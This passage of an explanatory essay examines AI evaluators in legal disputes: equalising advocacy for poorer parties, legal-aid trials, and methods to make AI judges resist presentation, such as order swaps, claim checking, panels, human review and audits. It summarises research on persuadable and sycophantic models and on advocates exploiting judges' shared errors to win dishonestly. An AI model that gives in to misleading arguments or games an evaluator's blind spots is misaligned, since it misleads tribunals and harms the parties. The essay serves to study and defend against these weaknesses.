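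Even an honest landlord couldn't say how much of the $50,000 to declare in each case. It works out to $50 per case if the landlord has a thousand disputes and $5,000 if it has ten, and the landlord doesn't yet know how many it will have. The tribunal would also have to decide how to count the hours of lawyers who edit the drafts.

A limit that parties can evade may be good enough if returns to spending are as flat as in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. A party that secretly spends ten times the limit would then gain only a point or two, but the limit would also have had little advantage to remove. It is probably easier to give tenants similar preparation to the landlord's, through a free simulator or a tenants' association, than to stop the landlord from preparing.

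### Page limits and forms

Anyone can check a page limit, and it keeps a party from overwhelming its opponent with text, much as the NIH's limit on applications keeps investigators from overwhelming reviewers. But the contractor can still write two hundred drafts of a five-page brief and submit the best one. When Suttle and Lillis limited every argument to 300 words, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest by a wide margin before most of the judges.

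Limits can also exclude relevant points. The contractor needs one sentence to claim that no extra work took place, while the subcontractor may need a page of dates and timesheets to disprove it. A tribunal could leave exhibits out of the page count, but then a party with more staff could move its argument into the exhibits.

A standard form goes further, because it leaves little to draft. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation in US federal courts had increased most in suits that require a lot of drafting. Filings in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the claim is a one-page form, did not rise. This suggests that AI has less to offer where the procedure requires little writing. The finding doesn't show who wins in those courts, and a landlord with good records may still do better there than a tenant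 with none.

### A public advocate for the poorer side

A publicly funded AI advocate would make a competent argument free for people who can't afford one. Human lawyers can't meet the need at present. Simshaw cites a 2021 count of 10,479 civil legal aid lawyers in the United States, or about one for every 10,000 people on low incomes.

Compute would be the cheap part of equalising advocacy. Roughly 15 million American civil cases a year involve someone without a lawyer. Running Gemini 4 Argon once on a legal task in each case would cost about $158 million, compared with $3 billion for one hour of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour. A real case would need more than one attempt, but the public could probably still afford a very good model.

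The main objection is that this improves only one side's advocacy. The contractor can respond with more compute, and the subcontractor may be left with the inferior machine help that Simshaw fears. The reply is that turning a poor brief into an adequate one usually matters more than improving a good one further. A company might also try to qualify for public help by suing through a subsidiary with no assets, so the programme would have to check who owns the claimant.

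In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 professionals in US public defence, which provides lawyers for people accused of crimes who can't afford one. The interviewees saw the most potential for AI in investigating evidence, such as going through large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom work and strategy. Cost, confidentiality and the poor quality of the tools held back adoption. The contractor also found its minutes of the site meeting by searching records, so a public advocate limited to drafting would lack much of what the contractor bought.

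### Making one side pay the other's costs

Under a loser-pays rule, a party with a strong case can spend money on its argument and expect to get it back. That helps a poorer party if someone will lend it the money first.

But the rule also encourages both sides to spend more, especially the side more likely to win. On the illustrative curve used earlier, the sensible amount to spend on compute for a $180,000 claim was about $1,240. A party with a 60% chance of winning expects to bear only 40 cents of each dollar it spends, so its sensible amount rises to about $3,100. Its opponent's rises to about $2,100.

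The rule can also deter people with small claims. Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of recovering a $600 deposit but would owe the landlord $2,000 in costs after a defeat. The tenant's expected gain is $360 and the expected loss is $800, so the tenant would do better not to sue. A one-way rule avoids this because a losing landlord pays the tenant's costs, but a losing tenant doesn't pay the landlord's.

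A matching rule would target unequal spending more directly, by giving the subcontractor a dollar to spend on argument for every dollar the contractor spent. This again depends on metering, and it gives the contractor a reason to hide its spending. Under a loser-pays rule, parties instead have a reason to declare every cost, and perhaps exaggerate, because they hope to recover it.

### Trials of free lawyers

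No published trial seems to have tested any of these measures before an AI evaluator. The closest evidence comes from experiments that offered randomly chosen people help from human lawyers or supervised law students.

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) examines people in the Boston area whose claims for unemployment benefits had gone to appeal. They had asked for help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which had too few law students to help them all. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) examines people facing eviction in Massachusetts, most of them before a specialised Housing Court. It also summarises a 1972 study of lawyers for young people in two juvenile courts, which the 1972 researchers called Zenith and Gotham. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a larger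 eviction trial in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Trial | Who received what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit appeals, Boston area | 78 people offered a student representative, 129 not | 76.4% won with the offer, 71.7% without |
| Evictions, Massachusetts | 85 offered full representation, 99 limited help | No significant difference |
| Zenith juvenile court | Some offered a lawyer, others not | 40% found delinquent with the offer, 56% without |
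| Gotham juvenile court | Some offered a lawyer, others not | No discernible difference |
| Evictions, Memphis | 307 offered a lawyer, 833 not | Having a lawyer cut eviction judgments by 22.5 points, from 61% |

The difference of 4.7 points in the benefit appeals could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. The offer lengthened cases by about 16 days. About a third of the office's clients had been wrongly refused by the agency and would eventually win, so many of these clients probably waited longer for their money.

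Greiner and Pattanayak stress that this doesn't mean the students were bad advocates. People who called the office may have been unusually capable, the issues may have been simple, or the hearings may have suited people without lawyers. The judges asked many of the questions themselves. If an evaluator also investigates, there may therefore be less of an advantage for equalised advocacy to remove.

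The Massachusetts eviction trial compared full legal representation with more limited help. Everyone first attended a class or met a lawyer, and those in the limited group could also get a lawyer for negotiations on the day of a hearing. People offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of lawyers' time on average, against an estimated 1.7 hours for the others. The extra hours made no detectable difference, which is consistent with diminishing returns, but the trial was too small to reliably detect anything except a large effect.

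The court also gave lawyers few chances to persuade anyone. Nearly all of the 137 disputes that reached litigation ended by agreement, and only seven had a hearing with evidence. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013), the same researchers compared full and limited help in another Massachusetts court. Caspi and Rafkin describe the two trials' findings as conflicting.

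Procedure may also explain the juvenile court results. The 1972 study attributed the lack of effect in Gotham to informal hearings dominated by the judge, who discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights. An excellent AI advocate might likewise make little difference for the subcontractor if the tribunal allowed no chance to challenge the draft award.

In Memphis, the lawyers' success depended on rental aid as well as argument. For the first part of the trial, they could help tenants apply to a public fund that paid overdue rent, and tenants with lawyers were 23.8 percentage points more likely to receive the money. After the fund closed in January 2023, lawyers still delayed quick evictions, but their effect on judgments within 180 days shrank to 8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other studies that Caspi and Rafkin cite found that rental aid alone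 also had little effect on evictions, so the combination of lawyers and aid seems to have mattered.

### Offering help and using it

An offer of help has a smaller effect than the help itself if some people ignore the offer and some without an offer find help elsewhere. In the benefit appeals, probably about 39% of the people without an offer found help elsewhere. Suppose having a representative raises a claimant's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and 95% of the people with an offer have a representative. The share of people with a representative then differs between the groups by 56 points, so their win rates differ by only about 8 points (0.56 × 15).

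In Zenith, 82.4% of the young people offered a lawyer had one, compared with 38.7% of the others. If the offer worked only by getting people lawyers, a 16-point fall in findings of delinquency implies a fall of about 37 points among those who had a lawyer because of the offer. The 22.5-point figure for Memphis is already an estimate of this kind.

A simpler comparison, between everyone who used a lawyer and everyone who didn't, could be biased because people who follow up an offer of representation may be better organised or have stronger cases. Greiner and Pattanayak wrote that they had never run that comparison and had no intention of doing so.

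People with access to a chatbot won't necessarily use it. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British legal reform charity JUSTICE, reports a survey from December 2025 and January 2026 in which 1,428 people had recently had a legal dispute. Only 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. According to New Law Journal, users were more likely to be younger, male and employed. The journal quotes JUSTICE's deputy legal director as saying that AI isn't helping the most excluded people.

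Suppose a court offers landlords and tenants the same free advocate, which raises a side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points if only that side uses it. If every landlord uses it but only one tenant in five does, landlords gain 15 points in 80% of cases and nothing in the other 20%, where both sides use it. Landlords' average chance of winning therefore rises by 12 points, even though both sides were offered the same help.

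### Trials of AI legal help

Researchers have so far given AI mostly to people who help litigants. In the field study behind Chien and Kim's *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), 91 legal aid professionals received free access to paid AI tools for at least a month. A quarter reported a medium or high increase in productivity, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, but this doesn't show whether their clients won more often. Chien and Kim think bots designed under legal aid lawyers' direction could reach far more people than better-equipped lawyers could.

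An experiment with benefits caseworkers had a clearer measure of quality. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot made caseworkers' answers 40% more accurate on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. But in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use of the chatbot tended to decline. Even trained staff may need continuing support to keep using a helpful tool.

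The most relevant experiments in courts are under way in Los Angeles, where nearly 92% of landlords and about 14% of tenants in eviction cases had lawyers in 2023. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a randomised trial of clearer notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. The researchers are also piloting an AI tool that directs people to legal help, and they plan to build an online dispute platform with the American Arbitration Association.

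*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registry entry for a trial with tenants in the same court. Bernal and Caspi plan to measure how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, get a lawyer or face an eviction order. The trial is due to end in December 2027 and has no results yet. If the help fails, counting answers as well as case outcomes should show whether tenants didn't use it or used it without changing the outcome.

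### An advocate for someone who isn't there

If a tenant never answers, a tribunal could appoint an AI advocate to look for faults in the landlord's case, so the tribunal would hear both sides. An advocate could do the same for the neighbour in the moderation appeal.

An AI tool called the Default Assistant already does part of this job. It checks a claimant's papers against the legal requirements for a default judgment and cites the passages it relies on. It reports to the court and doesn't argue for the defendant, but it looks for many of the errors a defendant's lawyer would raise. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested it with 66 law students. For requirements that involved searching many documents, it cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff usually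 have, so the researchers think the test probably understates the tool's benefit to court staff.

A landlord who knew the checklist could write papers that passed it. An appointed advocate could go further than the checklist and question the landlord's reasoning, but it would lack the tenant's side of the story. It could notice that the rent ledger doesn't add up, but it wouldn't know that the tenant had paid March's rent in cash. It also couldn't tell a platform that the man and his neighbour had never been friends unless someone asked her.

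### What matched advocates leave unequal

The same gap in knowledge can remain when both parties take part. A better model doesn't give the subcontractor an engineer's inspection or give an injured person the insurer's data on past claims.

The formula can hide this problem because m, the merits, reflects only the evidence the evaluator sees. The contractor's 40% chance applies if the evaluator sees the email from day three. If the subcontractor's owner has deleted that email, the contractor's chance might be 75% even with equally good advocates (d = 0).

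A tribunal could reduce these differences by appointing one engineer to report to both sides, or by ordering the parties to disclose relevant documents. The contractor received the email on day three, so such an order could put it before the tribunal even if the subcontractor's owner never found another copy.

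## Whether evaluators can resist presentation and still hear argument

Even with the day-three email in evidence, a well-written submission may persuade the arbitrator that the email doesn't matter. Evaluator debiasing is meant to reduce the influence of wording, emphasis and order while leaving the evaluator open to relevant facts and good legal points.

An evaluator that resists presentation but still hears argument lowers one part of k·d in the earlier formula and leaves the other unchanged. Suppose the contractor's lead of 0.85 consists of 0.60 from presentation and 0.25 from relevant points that the subcontractor missed. If presentation had no effect, the contractor's chance of winning would fall from 61% to about 46%. With equal advocates it would be 40%, but an evaluator could remove the remaining six percentage points only by ignoring arguments that may be right.

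### Why low persuadability is the wrong goal

An evaluator that always chose the first party, without reading the case, would score zero for persuadability in Suttle and Lillis's test, because each advocate argues for the first party about half the time. A tribunal that chose a model only for its low persuadability might therefore get one that can't follow an argument, as GPT-5 nano's results suggest.

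In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often an evaluator keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter, and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should. An evaluator that always gives the same verdict scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. They prove that neither score limits the other, so years of work on making evaluators stable may have done nothing to make them respond to relevant changes.

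One study asked seven AI judges whether claims in four domains went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the text changed only its format, tone or word order, while others made a claim broader or more certain. Three people checked how each edit affected the meaning. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the neutral edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

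The judges were especially poor at detecting removed hedges. Deleting a word such as "may" changed the verdict 21% of the time, compared with 44.5% for a change such as "some" to "all". If the same weakness appears in legal work, an advocate could turn "the email may have mentioned extra cost" into "the email mentioned extra cost", and the evaluator would often miss the change. Testing an evaluator only for stability would not reveal this weakness.

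### Changing what the evaluator reads

The cheapest method is to judge every case twice, with one copy of the evaluator reading the contractor's submission first and another reading the subcontractor's first. If both name the same winner, the decision stands. Otherwise, the tribunal needs another way to decide. A rule that the claimant loses would be simple, but landlords would then win every deposit dispute in which the copies disagreed. Sending these cases to a person is fairer, but at the rates Suttle and Lillis measured, that person could have to decide anywhere from 11% to 58% of cases.

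Reversing the order does not correct for style. If the contractor's brief is polished enough to win from either position, both copies will agree, and the tribunal may mistake their agreement for accuracy.

To reduce the effect of style, a tribunal can have a model rewrite both submissions in one plain format. The rewriter removes headings, emphasis and colourful phrases, states each point in a short sentence, and puts the points in a fixed order. The order may matter as much as the wording. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, submissions that opened with a precedent generally did better than those that opened with the wording of the law, but did worse when Gemini 3 Pro or one version of GPT-5.1 was judging. Part of that pattern probably reflects the strength of the cases, since a party can open with a precedent only if it has one.

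Rewriting text without changing its meaning is hard. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of the lengthened sentences, most human readers thought the meaning had changed. Revising the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected sentences containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the figure to 11%. A tribunal should probably check its rewriter in the same way, rather than rely on instructing it to be neutral.

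A third method is to check the parties' claims before deciding. A model lists each factual claim and the document that is supposed to support it. A second model opens the document and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unproven. The evaluator then reads the arguments alongside these results. The contractor's statement that it received nothing about extra cost in the first week would reach the evaluator marked as contradicted.

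Making claim-checking a separate step matters because evaluators don't reliably do it on their own. Elasky and colleagues found that, among the cases gpt-oss got wrong, it had checked something for itself in 35% after hearing one side, but in none after also hearing a critic.

Extraction can fail too. Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the main argument in each of 50 submissions as one about wording, purpose, precedent or the wider legal system. It matched the reviewed human label only half the time, although in most of the disagreements they examined, both answers were reasonable. A list of claims could therefore get each claim right and still miss the party's main argument. Nor can such a list settle whether an email that mentions extra cost counts as notice, because no document contains the answer.

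### Giving the evaluator a view of its own

An evaluator may be harder to sway if it has thought about the case before reading the arguments. In a contract dispute, for example, it could first read only the contract and the evidence, and record a provisional answer with reasons. It would then read the submissions and decide again. If it changed its answer, it would have to name the fact or legal point responsible, and saying that the contractor's account was more convincing wouldn't be enough.

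The provisional answer can become a prejudgment. In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided trials, when models saw their own first answers, GPT-5.1 became harder to sway and the Claude models became much easier to sway. A tribunal could avoid both effects by having a fresh copy of the model read the arguments without seeing the first answer, then comparing the two answers.

Hearing both sides doesn't always correct a mistaken first view. In Carro and colleagues' panels, debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 evaluators further towards the belief the researchers had given them, whether it was true or false. The researchers had instructed the evaluators to hold these beliefs, which may partly explain the shift.

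The evaluator can also search the law and the evidence for points that neither party raised, such as an earlier ruling on whether an email can serve as notice. In effect, the tribunal pays for part of the search that only the contractor could afford, so the subcontractor no longer loses a good point just by failing to find it. This reduces an advantage for the contractor that better rules on writing don't address.

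But Suttle and Lillis cite a standard account of the right to a fair hearing, under which a decision must rest only on material that the parties had a chance to address. The tribunal should therefore send the parties the ruling and invite comments. The contractor will probably write better comments and so regain some of its advantage, but it would still have less of an advantage than if the subcontractor had never heard of the ruling.

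### Training a model to tell good arguments from bad

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to accept corrections and resist misinformation. They asked nine models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. After each answer, they sent three messages in a row, arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

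On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave up 51% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. So it had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, but misleading messages still cut its accuracy from 56% to 27%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, agreed with nearly everything, giving up 97% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones.

Tan and colleagues then trained the Llama model on pairs of responses, rewarding the better one in each pair. One version learned only from examples of resisting misleading messages. Another, the balanced version, also learned from examples of accepting correct ones. On the safety questions, the balanced version was 76.5% accurate after misleading messages, compared with 4.2% for the original model. Only balanced training improved both resistance and openness. Training the model only to resist did not, nor did instructing it to accept correct information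 and avoid being swayed by errors.

This is the most direct evidence that training can pursue both goals at once. However, the researchers knew the right answer to every question, and therefore which messages the model should accept. Nobody has such answers for the split appeals. A tribunal could train its model on settled questions of law, but it would have to test whether the skill carried over to close ones. The experiment also presented one side at a time, and a model that learns to reject a bad argument presented alone may still favor the better-written of two opposing arguments.

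### Panels and shared mistakes

If an evaluator always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of question, advocates can exploit it by steering the case towards that kind of question, which they couldn't do if the mistakes were random. Carro and colleagues report that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the danger.

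The case for using a panel of evaluators depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each decide 80% of cases correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and adding more evaluators brings it closer to 100%. If half of each evaluator's errors are common to all of them, a majority vote of three is right about 87% of the time. Adding more evaluators can't raise that above 90%, because they all get the same 10% of cases wrong, and a well-prepared advocate would look for those cases.

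Carro and colleagues' weak results for AI panels fit the theory in one respect, because majority votes preserved the errors that members shared. Their mixed panels had seven members drawn from five models, with varied personas. Members in the minority on these panels gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (28% vs. 11%). On panels of copies of one model, they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues didn't test votes among different models without discussion, which would be the simplest mixed panel for a tribunal to run.

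Different models can still share a bias. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as markers of mathematics and reasoning answers, the three best judges all tended to be too generous. About 60–65% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted. A tribunal should therefore choose panel members by comparing their mistakes on the same cases, rather than relying on different brands.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

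Most procedures end with a human who reviews the doubtful cases. The tribunal can send this reviewer any case in which the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, the panel split, or the evaluator reported low confidence. This concentrates expensive human review where an error is most likely, but it misses errors that show none of these signs.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model's confidence reveals serious flaws in its reasoning. One model wrote an assessment using a scoring guide, and another audited it. The first model's confidence would be lower for a flawed piece of reasoning than for a sound one about 80% of the time. For the auditor, the figure was only 63%, not far above the 50% expected from chance. An evaluator that reviews other people's arguments does something closer to the auditor's job, so its confidence may be a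 poor guide to which cases need human review.

People's confidence helps predict whether they are right, but only up to a point. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61.3% of people who judged after reading a debate were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the judgments.

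A reviewer can also introduce new errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, prior beliefs and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error when people judge an AI's work. A reviewer who reads the AI's draft verdict first may simply agree with it. It would be safer to give reviewers the evidence and the original submissions, and to show them the AI's verdict only after they have written their own.

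### The notice dispute, step by step

Suppose the arbitrator in the $180,000 dispute uses all of these methods except special training. Two separate models first read the contract and the evidence. One model's answer is that the day-three email was probably valid notice, and the other's is that it probably wasn't. The tribunal stores both answers where later evaluators can't see them.

Next, a rewriter puts the submissions into plain language. The subcontractor's owner had written, "I emailed them on day three about the extra cost and their project manager wrote back 'understood, carry on'." The rewriter shortens this to "The subcontractor mentioned extra cost by email on day three." This is true but leaves out the reply, which may be the strongest evidence that the contractor treated the email as notice. The owner has a chance to correct the new version but reads it quickly and approves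 it.

A claim checker that works from the rewritten text cannot detect the omission. One that works from the original submissions lists the reply as a separate claim, finds it in the evidence and reports that it is missing from the rewritten version. It also marks as false the contractor's claim to have heard nothing in the first week. The tribunal should therefore run the rewriting and the claim check separately and compare the results.

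The evaluator then searches for relevant law and finds a ruling that accepted an email as notice under a similar clause. Each party gets a page to respond. The contractor's lawyers point out that the contract in that case didn't require a formal claim, while the owner writes only that the ruling supports the subcontractor. A person reading both responses might not realise that the owner could have answered the lawyers' point in the reply.

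Three different models now decide the case, each reading the submissions in both orders. Four of the six verdicts favour the contractor and two favour the subcontractor. Because the verdicts differ, the case goes to a human arbitrator, who reads the original submissions and notices the reply. The subcontractor may still lose, but the loss would not be due to a rewriter shortening a sentence.

Six verdicts for the contractor would be more worrying. All three models might have learned from the same kind of contracts that "notice" means a formal letter. Their verdicts would then be stable, unanimous and confident, and if the tribunal reviewed only doubtful cases, no person would see this one. The tribunal could catch some of these errors by also having people review a random sample of unanimous cases. If they reviewed one in twenty, they would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 such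 errors.

### An audit before deployment

An institution could test its whole procedure before any real party depended on it. It would start with several hundred cases like those it expects to hear, some close and some with a known answer. For each case, auditors would prepare two versions of each side's submission, one for a poorer party and one for a richer party. The poorer version might be a single draft that a cheap model wrote from unsorted emails, while the richer one might come from the best model available, with a full search of the evidence and many rehearsals.

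Each case would then run four ways, with the richer submission on either side and the parties in either order. Further runs would use equal submissions as a baseline. The auditors would also make small edits, some that should not affect the decision, such as removing a hedge, and some that should, such as adding a decisive document.

The audit should include rehearsal because advocates will steer an evaluator toward the questions it finds difficult. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* distinguishes the questions that human judges normally receive from those that trained debaters would lead them to. An evaluator that is wrong on 2% of ordinary questions could still misjudge many cases if an advocate had learned which questions it gets wrong and raised them.

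Cases with known answers are hard to find. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, thinks that proof of greater accuracy could considerably strengthen the case for AI judges, but asks how anyone could supply it. Benchmarks offer a partial solution. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, used contract questions with known answers and found that adding a judge model to a debate between AI advocates improved accuracy in all three set-ups. But a benchmark question is much tidier than a dispute with four years of correspondence. An institution could supplement these questions with invented disputes in which lawyers have planted the decisive fact.

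The answer key also needs testing. Across five public sets of test questions, Chen and colleagues reproduced 55% to 67% of the correct answers from surface features alone. In one set, the shorter response was correct 59.7% of the time. If the deserving party in an audit also tends to have the shorter brief, an evaluator that simply favors short briefs will look accurate.

The auditors should also look at how the evaluator reached its verdicts. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* recommends checking whether an evaluator responds to criticism by verifying something or merely takes the critic's word for it. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their judges' choice of winner occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning they had just given. In a real dispute, the party with the better lawyers would be more likely to spot such a contradiction.

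The table shows invented results for two evaluators.

| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the richer party deserves to win | 97% | 73% |
| Right answer when the poorer party deserves to win | 90% | 69% |
| Verdict changes when a decisive document is added | 88% | 30% |
| Stronger advocate's win rate in close cases | 62% | 53% |

Evaluator B is less persuadable than Evaluator A and leaves a smaller gap between deserving rich and poor parties (four points instead of seven). But a poor party with a good case would much prefer Evaluator A. An audit that reported only persuadability, or only the gap, would recommend the wrong evaluator.

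It takes about 780 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that the stronger advocate wins 55% of the time rather than 50%. For a 60% win rate, it takes about 200. Running 15 cases hundreds of times isn't a substitute, because the result might depend on those 15 disputes. Repetition also can't remove a consistent bias, a problem AISI raises about models that grade AI tests.

The institution would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the rewriter. It should publish the results but keep the cases secret, since repeat players would otherwise practise on them.

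### Who should set the limit

No audit can determine how much influence a better advocate should have. Suttle and Lillis call this "ultimately a political question", which depends partly on how a justice system should treat less able people. Numbers make it easier to debate. If the rules let the stronger advocate win 60% of balanced cases, the contractor's chance in the notice dispute would rise from 40% to 50%, so the contractor would win about 100 more of every 1,000 such disputes. With a limit of 55%, the contractor would win about 50 more.

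The company that sells the evaluator shouldn't choose the limit, because a strict one could cost it sales. A private arbitration provider has a similar problem if large companies choose the provider in their contracts, since they might prefer an evaluator that responds to advocacy they can afford. Courts have less commercial interest, but they want to clear their backlogs, and the savings from AI would be easier to see than the cases it decided wrongly.

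A legislature or a public rules committee would be a better choice, provided tenants, small firms and people without lawyers had a say. An independent auditor could then measure whether each system met the standard. The standard should also set minimums for accuracy and for responding to relevant evidence, or providers could meet it with an evaluator like B.

The right limit may differ between proceedings. Two companies that can both afford good models might knowingly accept the risk of a fairly persuadable evaluator in return for a quick decision. A tenant facing eviction usually has no such choice and has more to lose, so the limit there should be stricter, with a right to have a person decide the case afresh. But if that person wouldn't be available for a year, a tenant waiting for a $600 deposit might reasonably prefer the imperfect evaluator.
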